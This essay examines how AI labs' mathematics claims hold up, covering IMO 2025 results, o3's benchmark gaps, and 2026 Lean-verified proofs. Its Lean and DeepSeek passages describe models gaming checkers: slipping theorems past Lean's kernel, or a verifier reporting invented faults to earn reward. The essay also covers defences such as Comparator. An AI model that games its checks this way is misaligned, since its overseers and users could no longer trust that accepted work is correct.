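*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing models. Nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of the help on his list, so a system that writes five complete proofs must be very capable, no matter how many copies it used. I think this is right about whether AI could solve such problems at all.

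They are stronger objections to comparisons with the students, who each worked alone, and to any guess about what a customer would get from a product with far less compute.

### What the solved problems say about ability

The 2025 exam was a poor test of how far AI had advanced. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates the hardest problems 50. The five solved problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. An earlier version of Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Both new models could therefore earn 35 points without solving anything harder than AI had solved before. Epoch AI was more impressed by their reliability, since each system submitted one answer per problem and gave complete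 solutions to all five.

A public model soon appeared to match the private models' results. Epoch AI mentions a professor who reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five problems correctly without extra training, using a new harness in which the model checked and improved its own proofs. Nobody had independently verified the result. According to a commenter on the coordinator's post, the prompts included hints, such as a suggestion to try induction on problem 1.

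Google's internal gold-medal model was probably far ahead of the public models, even though the six Olympiad problems did not distinguish it from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro with a good harness. Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger test of 30 problems, arranged as five Olympiad-style exams, three of them new, and had human experts grade the proofs. The internal model earned 65.7% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 17.6% by itself and 24.8% with the professor's harness, and the best model from another company earned 23.3%.

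Google ran this test itself and had used the same problems while developing the model, which may have raised the score. Even so, 65.7% is an average of about 28 out of 42 points per paper, seven below the 2025 gold cutoff. The model scored 32 on a reworded version of the 2024 IMO and averaged about 26 on the three new papers, which may have been harder than the real 2025 paper.

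## What happened when announced models were released

When a company releases a model it has already announced, outsiders can test it and compare their score with the announced one. This is an imperfect natural experiment, because companies tend to change the model, the harness and the compute together. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored much lower after release than headlines had led people to expect.

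### o3's two scores

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems it attempted on FrontierMath. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own score of about 10% for the released model. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) advised readers to keep trusting benchmarks but to "dig into the version numbers".

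OpenAI's December chart had already included a lower figure. The bar for o3 had two shades, and only the lighter part reached 25%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, put the lower score at 10% or less in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post by a former IMO silver medallist. Readers had to guess what the shades meant. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) cites the caption of OpenAI's earlier chart for o1, where the solid bar showed accuracy on a single attempt and the shaded part showed a majority vote among 64 attempts. The o3 chart may have used the same convention. On the launch livestream, OpenAI's Mark Chen said only that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings".

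Epoch AI's 10% is close to the lower figure, so a forecast based on the darker part of the bar would have been nearly right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the gap between 10% and 25% may be due to OpenAI using a stronger harness, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. OpenAI also later confirmed that the model it released was different from the one it had announced.

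The different problems can't have been the main cause of the gap. OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems, and 25% of 180 is 45. Epoch AI tested the released model on 290, and 10% of 290 is 29. Even if the 290 included all 180 of OpenAI's problems, and all 29 successes were among them, the released model would have scored only 16% on OpenAI's set.

Some people also suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on FrontierMath's problems, because it had paid for the benchmark and held most of the problems and solutions. If so, the December score would mean little. Tests of OpenAI's released models don't support this suspicion. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between those models' scores on the problems OpenAI held and on those it did not. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's later model GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the hardest problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that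 Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI. But these tests can't rule out that OpenAI trained the December version of o3 on the problems, because outsiders never had access to that version.

The best evidence about harness and compute comes from o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could run Python code, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's harness also lets models run Python, so Python alone doesn't explain the gap. Glazer, who had the written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run, described it as an extremely long internal dialogue in which the model caught many of its own errors and backtracked. He was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance from the model. Long reasoning probably helped o3 in the same way, though Glazer did not claim to know how OpenAI produced the higher scores.

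Allowing a model to write more has a smaller effect. In October 2025, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times its usual budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and its score rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems with the usual budget, so part of the four-point gain was chance. OpenAI must have done more with o3 than raise its token limit.

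### The same test before and after

ARC Prize, a nonprofit organisation, tested o3 both before and after its release. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles in which a solver works out the rule behind patterns of coloured squares. These aren't mathematics problems, but the comparison is cleaner than the one on FrontierMath because the same outside organisation used the same kind of test set both times, 100 tasks that it keeps mostly private. ARC Prize published the preview scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the later ones in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

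| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |

The preview scored about 12 points higher when OpenAI had ARC Prize run it with 172 times as much compute. The released model at its medium setting scored 23 points below the preview's lower-compute run. It failed to return an answer on seven tasks, which ARC Prize marked as wrong, but answering all seven correctly would have raised its score only to 60%.

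ARC Prize said that all the released compute tiers were smaller than the version it had tested. OpenAI also told the organisation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on that dataset. Because the compute, the model and its training all changed, nobody can say how many of the 23 points came from compute alone. That much compute would have been hard to sell anyway, as the larger preview run cost about $5,000 per task according to Interconnects.

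At the high reasoning setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and these tended to be the easier ones. It got 82% of those answers right, not far below the preview's best score, but its score would be about 30% if the missing answers counted as failures. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard for this reason.

According to the blog post, Glazer, an expert on FrontierMath, said the day after o3 was announced that he expected it to "crush the IMO". But the released o3 scored only 7 points in the tests by Balunovic and colleagues.

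### How one model can earn both scores

With 32 independent tries, a 10% chance of solving a problem becomes about 97%. It would be a mistake to apply this to a whole benchmark and conclude that a model scoring 10% would reach 97% with 32 tries. A score of 10% rarely means that the model has a 10% chance on every problem. If problem *i* has its own success probability *p*ᵢ, the expected share of problems solved at least once is the average of

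1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

over all the problems.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, a model always solves five, has a 25% chance of solving each of another 20, and never solves the other 75. With one try per problem, it solves five of those 20 on average, for a score of 10%. With 32 tries per problem, the same model almost certainly solves all 20 at least once, which raises its score to 25%. More tries would not raise the score further.

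Real models behave much like this. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark's first three tiers. The table's last column shows what would have happened if every problem had been equally hard for GPT-5.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | If all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
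| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99.9% |

Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none of them.

These results suggest that repeated attempts explain only part of the gap between o3's announced and measured scores. The announced score was about 2.5 times the one Epoch AI measured, while 32 runs raised GPT-5's score by a factor of 1.6. The closest comparison is o4-mini, which OpenAI released together with o3. It scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch AI's April tests, and 20 runs together solved 33%, roughly double. These figures also overstate the benefit of repeated attempts, because Epoch AI had the answer key and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right. OpenAI's harness would normally have had to choose one answer without the key.

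Choosing among a model's answers is hard on FrontierMath because a wrong number looks much like a right one. One method, voting, takes the most common answer. In the invented example, voting works on the 20 uncertain problems as long as the wrong answers are scattered. If the model gives the right answer on 25% of tries and the same wrong answer on 40%, more tries make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one.

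Epoch AI gave the released Deep Think a hard problem from the 2024 Olympiad ten times. The problem asks for the smallest value of a constant, which is 2. Nine attempts answered 1, so a majority vote would have discarded the best attempt, which found an example showing that the constant had to be at least 2 but never completed the proof.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after release

Google released Deep Think on 1 August 2025 to subscribers paying $250 a month (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). This version scored 61% on the 2025 Olympiad in Google's own evaluation, or about 26 points, compared with 35 for the gold-level system.

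Epoch AI tested the product on FrontierMath, which consists of research-style questions with short answers. It scored 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4, both the highest Epoch AI had measured at the time, even though it was clearly weaker at the Olympiad than the announced system. It solved five Tier 4 problems. Jonathan Novak, who wrote one of them, said that Deep Think's approach was identical to the one he had in mind. The product also exceeded the 25% that OpenAI had announced for o3 less than eight months earlier, although Deep Think had web search and Epoch AI's usual harness did not.

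The 29% depends partly on how Epoch AI ran the test. Google offered no way to run Deep Think automatically, so four people typed in the 350 problems by hand over several days. When Deep Think failed to respond, they tried again, up to ten times. They also accepted nine correct answers that Deep Think had given in the wrong format. Under stricter marking, its scores would have been about 26% and 8%. Accepting these answers was reasonable, since the format was only for Epoch AI's convenience, but it raised the scores by as much as some new models improve on earlier ones.

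Deep Think did much worse on the two Olympiad problems from 2024, failing all ten attempts at each. One is the problem about a constant described above, which tests the ability to write intricate proofs. The other tests creativity. A snail called Turbo must cross a grid containing hidden monsters, and the task is to find how many attempts it needs to be sure of getting across. The answer, surprisingly, is three. Deep Think answered "three" in four of its ten attempts, each time with completely wrong reasoning. All four would have counted as correct on a test like FrontierMath, which marks only the final answer.

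The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each one needed. Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more knowledge or precision, but the creativity rating made little difference. Epoch AI suggests that a model that knows enough of the literature can solve a problem that would require creativity from somebody who knows less. It is therefore hard to tell from these results whether a lack of creativity limits the model.

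Two mathematicians also tried Deep Think on their own work and found it useful, with reservations. Paata Ivanisvili found that in six of eight cases it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. Dan Romik gave it two research-level problems of his own. It solved one by recognising which known techniques applied, but failed on the other, which he thought needed more original thinking.

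Customers can learn a good deal about the product from this, but much less about the gold-level system, which might have solved the snail problem given several hours.

### When gold-level performance reached the public

Google gave its gold-level model to only a few mathematicians, so other outsiders had to use different models to reach that level. In July 2025, the month of the contest, the public Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to match the private systems when run in the harness described in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025).

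In this harness, the model writes a solution and then tries to improve it. The same model, prompted to act as a strict examiner, then lists every error and gap it can find. The model revises its solution in response, and the cycle repeats. The harness accepts a solution only if it passes the examiner five times. The checks give the model a way to recognise a good attempt, and the extra steps give it more time to think. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each later step provided a new allowance.

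The first versions of the paper included hints to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Huang and Yang later solved both problems without the hints, using more computation. By 1 October 2025 they had used each of three public models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, to solve the first five problems without hints. So outsiders could reach gold level with hints in July 2025, and without them by the start of October.

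Some caution is warranted. No Olympiad coordinator marked these proofs, although Huang and Yang published them in full. They report an accuracy of about 85.7%, which would be 36 points, but five perfect solutions and a zero total 35. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data may have included solutions. Huang and Yang write that they ran the procedure "some number of times", so readers know no more about the number of attempts than they do for OpenAI or Google.

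The strongest evidence for the harness comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. After Huang and Yang published their code, the MathArena team ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the contest's problems. The combination scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd. In this test, outsiders ran a fixed harness on new problems, which nobody could do with OpenAI's or Google's gold-level systems during the 2025 Olympiad.

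In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model built for writing proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model also solved the first five problems of the 2025 Olympiad, with mathematical experts judging the proofs.

DeepSeek trained the model to judge proofs as well as write them. Experts scored a set of proofs as complete, slightly flawed or wrong, and a checking model learned to predict their scores. The checking model could have earned full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score but reporting faults that didn't exist, so DeepSeek trained another model to check that the reported faults were real. The proof-writing model then earned most of its reward for good proofs and the rest for assessing them accurately, so it earned more by reporting an error than by falsely claiming that a proof was correct.

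For the Olympiad, the system began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the criticisms, and wrote a new proof for each pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. On a problem that took all 16 rounds, the system would have written about 8,000 proofs.

That is a lot of work for one Olympiad problem, which helps explain how a company could have a gold-level system that it didn't want to sell. The paper also makes it more plausible that OpenAI's experimental system did return "no answer" on problem 6. DeepSeek's model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs on the problems it failed to solve, so a model of that period could evidently learn to detect its own failures.

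### What later success says about the original claims

Public models' success on the 2025 Olympiad makes the private results only slightly easier to believe, because most observers expected public models to improve anyway. For example, a reader in July 2025 might have been 90% sure that OpenAI's model had written its proofs without human repairs. That reader might have put the chance of a public system reaching gold within six months at 95% if this was true and 70% if it wasn't. A public gold in that time would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raise the reader's confidence from 90% to 92%. If no public system had reached gold, the ratio would have been one-sixth, and confidence would have fallen to 60%. Public success doesn't show how many attempts OpenAI made or how much compute it used.

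An equal score on six problems does not show equal ability. On the 30 problems that Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's harness earned less than half as many points as the internal gold-level model. If both tests are fair, the harness closed the gap between the two models on the 2025 exam but left most of it on other problems.

DeepSeek's result is better evidence that the wider gap was closing. Shao and colleagues found DeepSeekMath-V2 competitive with Google's gold-level model on the same 30 problems and better on a set of 30 easier ones. DeepSeek's own experts marked its proofs, following Google's guidelines, so some of the difference could come from the markers. Even so, a little over four months after the Olympiad, outsiders could download a model that reportedly came close to the private system on many more than five proofs.

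Later tests on the 2025 problems can measure how reliably a newer model solves them. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes an average over four runs for Gemini 3 Deep Think, with independent experts marking the solutions. An average includes bad runs, which a single submission can leave out. But the problems had been public for seven months by then, and a new model's average can't show how often the 2025 model would have succeeded.

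In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both of o3's scores come from the older version. On the corrected version, Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Public models have now gone far beyond what OpenAI announced in December 2024. To check o3's 25% score, outsiders would need the December model and the harness OpenAI used with it.

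## Proofs published without the model that wrote them

A published proof is the work itself, unlike a benchmark score, which is a company's summary of what its model did. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would therefore be just as easy to check if the company deleted every copy of the model behind it.

OpenAI published proofs from internal models five times between February and October 2026. Over those months, much of the checking moved from human readers to the Lean proof assistant, but it still takes people, time and sometimes a very large computer.

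### Proofs that experts had to read

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems whose authors had solved them but withheld the solutions so that no model could look them up. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that at least five were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed that its proof of problem 2 was correct, but no longer did after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Several more attempts were still under review.

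A competent reader can miss a gap in a proof written in ordinary prose, and specialised fields have few competent readers. Google DeepMind had this difficulty with its agent Aletheia, which seemed to solve six of the ten problems, though experts disagreed about one of the proofs, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

Outsiders chose the First Proof problems and OpenAI published an attempt at every one, so readers can calculate a success rate, which they can't do for most announcements. Five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The result also doesn't measure what one version of the model could do alone. OpenAI researcher James Lee said that the model was still in training, solved two problems at first, and solved at least three more as it improved. Staff sometimes suggested strategies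 worth retrying, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls the human prompting "rule-breaking" and reports that OpenAI later thought a simple prompting strategy would be enough.

On 20 May, OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. For any fixed exponent *c* above 1, such as 1.01, the number should stay below *n*^*c* once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed *c* above 1, for arbitrarily large *n*.

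Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI disproves the unit distance conjecture*, and a companion paper presents it in a more readable form. Their support mattered because OpenAI had recently damaged its credibility on AI mathematics. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash in October 2025, when OpenAI staff celebrated GPT-5 for mathematical breakthroughs that were actually existing solutions it had found in the literature.

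Other mathematicians then built on the disproof, which they could do with the published argument alone. The original argument gave no explicit value for the exponent, and a later paper showed that 1.014 works. OpenAI lists several more papers that followed from the disproof, including one that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

On 26 June, five weeks after the announcement, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI said he had steered ChatGPT to a complete, machine-checked version of the counterexample in Lean. A mathematician quoted on skybrian-links looked through the code, found some of it horrible and some of it decent, and realised that it did contain a proof.

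### Proofs that came with Lean code

People used to translate proofs into Lean and similar languages by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). By September 2026, Anthropic could use an AI to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. Once formalisation was this quick, a company could publish a new theorem and its Lean proof together.

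On 1 August, OpenAI published proofs of ten results from an internal version of Astra without releasing the model. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and then it formalised each argument in Lean. One result proves that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central open question in group theory. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them. A Lean check covers only correctness, not attribution. According to Scientific American, experts who read the paper complained that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

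The Navier–Stokes proof followed on 8 September. OpenAI says its agents reached it about 88 hours after the first of them started. Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens, and the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean, so checking the result does not require reading the messages.

In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. Within a finite time, the fluid's speed grows without bound at a singularity, although its energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions. A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth, and C and D require a proof that it can break down. OpenAI proved C and D, which resolves the prize problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute posed it. The proof does not settle whether the motion can break down without an external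 force, though a reader who saw only the headline might think it did.

### What Lean checks, step by step

A Lean proof starts with definitions and a theorem stated in terms of them. The author, human or AI, then writes a proof, often as a series of short commands that Lean expands into explicit logical steps. Lean's kernel checks these steps against the rules of its logic. If it accepts them, the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports.

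An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same object, and the third is the axiom of choice. But an author can declare others, and could even declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean's kernel would accept the proof because any statement follows from itself.

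A gap in a proof can cause the same problem. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry", which it treats as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even if it depends on an earlier result with an unfinished proof. A separate command lists every axiom the theorem depends on. If it lists only the three standard ones, the proof has no such gap and no extra assumption.

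This is enough protection against honest mistakes, but not against an author who attacks the checking process, for example by using Lean's programming features to add a theorem that the kernel never examined. The Lean Language Reference advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. A model could produce such a proof without bad intentions. If training rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, a trick that gets past the checker earns the same reward as a real proof.

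Lean's logic could itself contain a contradiction, but this is unlikely. Hales cites work from 1997 showing that a closely related logic can be translated into standard set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory, which would be a problem for mathematics well beyond AI.

### How the wrong theorem can pass

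The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one in the announcement. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. If someone wrote this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement would be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement.

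No one could prove that false version, so the failed proof would reveal the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that for every number *N* there are two primes larger than *N* that differ by 2. If the author leaves out "larger than *N*", the primes 3 and 5 satisfy the statement for every *N*, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of this trivial statement.

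An expert would spot either mistake in seconds, but some statements are much longer. Mathlib doesn't yet contain all the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and Buzzard describes a draft statement that depends on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

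He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its system proved it. This is less circular than it sounds, because the theorem says that a list is complete. If a mistaken definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would probably be false and have no proof. The argument would not work for the twin primes, where the mistake makes the theorem easier to prove.

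### How Comparator blocks tricks

Comparator is a program for checking Lean proofs from people or AI systems that the checker doesn't trust. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, originally wrote it for competitions between AI systems. The checker writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The other side supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the program then works roughly as follows:

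1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and exports the result as data. Code hidden in the solution therefore can't tamper with the rest of the check.
2. It compares every definition that the challenge's theorem uses with the definition of the same name in the solution. If the solution has quietly changed the meaning of "prime", the check fails.
3. It finds every axiom that the proof depends on and rejects any that the checker hasn't allowed. This catches both hidden assumptions and unfinished proofs.
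4. It runs the exported proof through the kernel from the beginning. A theorem that skipped the kernel in the author's version can't skip it here.

The checker can also run a second kernel, called nanoda, which other programmers wrote in a different language.

All this depends on the challenge file. If it states the wrong theorem, Comparator will confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. When members of the Lean community discussed generating challenge files automatically, one warned that taking the files from an untrusted source such as an AI seemed like "an easy trap for correctness". OpenAI's repository of October results includes its own challenge files, which are convenient, but an outsider still has to read them or write new ones.

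Another problem arises when the challenge leaves the answer blank as well as the proof. Suppose the task is to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, and to prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. A solver could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer, and Comparator would accept the proof because the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. For this reason, according to Comparator's documentation, a person or another program must always look at the answer.

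### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They also found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

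A single sign error caused all three withdrawals. It invalidated one manuscript's argument, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. None of the three had a Lean proof. Readers had had only a day to look for errors, so three out of 722 is not a reliable estimate of the release's error rate.

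The same kind of dependence affects one of the most important results. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is the question of whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof that no algorithm can do this relies on two other new results from the release. Nobody had confirmed either by 10 October.

Counts of the Lean proofs differ, partly because people counted different things. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported Lean proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, on 8 October. Leech and colleagues' figure of 42% may be close to this if they were counting problems, since 42% of the 372 problems is about 156. OpenAI had promised to add more formalisations, and by 12 November Buzzard was writing that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

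Of the 290 theorems that Buzzard counted as having Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this corollary impressive, but it is not the conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture. The code for the other 250 or so theorems does state the main result. Buzzard added that people had not yet run all the necessary tests on many of these, although he had no reason to expect failures.

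For some of the biggest results, the statement is easy to check. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, where the real part is exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians couldn't rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width near the edge of the region around that line. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues saw little room for rigging the statement.

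### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Six weeks later, this way of checking had its most thorough test, on the Riemann hypothesis itself. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release, which consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Number theorists, who would normally have started by reading the argument, could start by running the code.

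The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative announced the next day that the proof was correct. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the community answered the four questions Buzzard had posted on his blog eight days before the proof appeared.

The statement was easy to check because Alpöge had proved the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which Lean experts and number theorists had examined many times. Compiling the code was harder because it takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory and he had to borrow one from the company. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people reported that the code compiled, and their exported proof files were identical.

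To rule out a switched definition or an extra axiom, the community wrote a fresh file that imported only Mathlib and restated the hypothesis. The tools Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that this was the theorem Alpöge had proved. Finally, several independently written kernels checked the exported 61.6-gigabyte proof, in case Lean's official kernel had a bug. That kernel had had one before, which its developers fixed within four hours of its discovery. The check took Nanoda just under 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three.

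Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the joint announcement expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Checking the proof did not require Claude or knowing which version of Claude had helped write it.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes Lean-checked results but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. This is a weak reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis, because dozens of people ran the check and separately written programs agreed. Friedman has a much better point about understanding, since 17 million lines of code won't teach many people why the hypothesis is true.

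### What a proof shows about its author

A check like this settles the claim about the result. The proof also shows that some combination of model, harness and people was able to find it, but not how much the people contributed or who had which idea. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he started in a simpler setting and steered the work towards another in which he might combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. OpenAI's staff collected the most useful insights from different groups of agents and passed them on, including to the group that solved Navier–Stokes.

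The success rate doesn't follow from a proof either, but a proof of a famous theorem is better evidence about it than a proof of an obscure one, because there are few famous problems and mathematicians listed them long before the model existed. For example, a strong system might solve one in ten problems of a certain difficulty, and a weak one might solve one in a thousand. The table shows how likely each is to solve at least one problem, assuming the attempts are independent.

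| Problems tried | Strong system solves at least one | Weak system solves at least one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 65 |
| 500 | almost 100% | 39% | 2.5 |

OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, so the row for ten problems is roughly right for Navier–Stokes. One success in that row strongly favours the strong system. The unit-distance disproof is harder to place in the table. OpenAI found it while testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, of which there are hundreds. If the collection was large, the bottom row fits better, although the unit-distance problem was among his best known. For the ten August results, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it tried without success.

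Even a strong result for Navier–Stokes demonstrates only the capability of the whole system. Ten thousand agents worked for days while staff passed ideas between them, so their success is weak evidence of what one agent would do with one prompt.

A list of hundreds of results can set a meaningful minimum for a model's success rate, because the number of suitable open problems is limited. If OpenAI could have found at most 10,000 problems of the kind in its October release, the roughly 234 it claimed to have fully solved would put its success rate at 2.3% or higher, even if it had tried all 10,000. A single theorem would guarantee only 0.01%. OpenAI said it tried about 4,000 problems, which would raise the rate to nearly 6%. These percentages depend on the proofs being correct, and more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof when Leech and colleagues counted.

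The October results also came from many areas of mathematics, so they can't all be due to one lucky idea. OpenAI says it got most of them by giving a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, they are a much better guide than the Navier–Stokes result to what a mathematician could expect from the model on her own problem.

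Published proofs are a poorer guide to how a model performs on the hardest problems. A long list of proofs can consist mostly of answers to questions that few people had worked on, whereas experts had tried and failed for about 90 years to settle Navier–Stokes. The October release contained a few results at that level, including the one about the zeros of the zeta function. But OpenAI says its standard procedure did not produce that result, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more computation than the rest.

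## What the companies disclosed about failures, compute and prompts

A published proof leaves out most of what a reader needs to estimate a model's success rate. Only the company knows how many problems it tried, what the runs cost and how much its staff helped. After two months of complaints from mathematicians, OpenAI disclosed more of this in October 2026 than it had in August, but it still left out a lot.

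### Tao's list of missing information

Terence Tao described the gaps in a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's main international conference. In the essay based on that lecture, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he writes the disputed claim as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. Two people can disagree about whether AI "does research mathematics" simply because they fill in each "some" differently.

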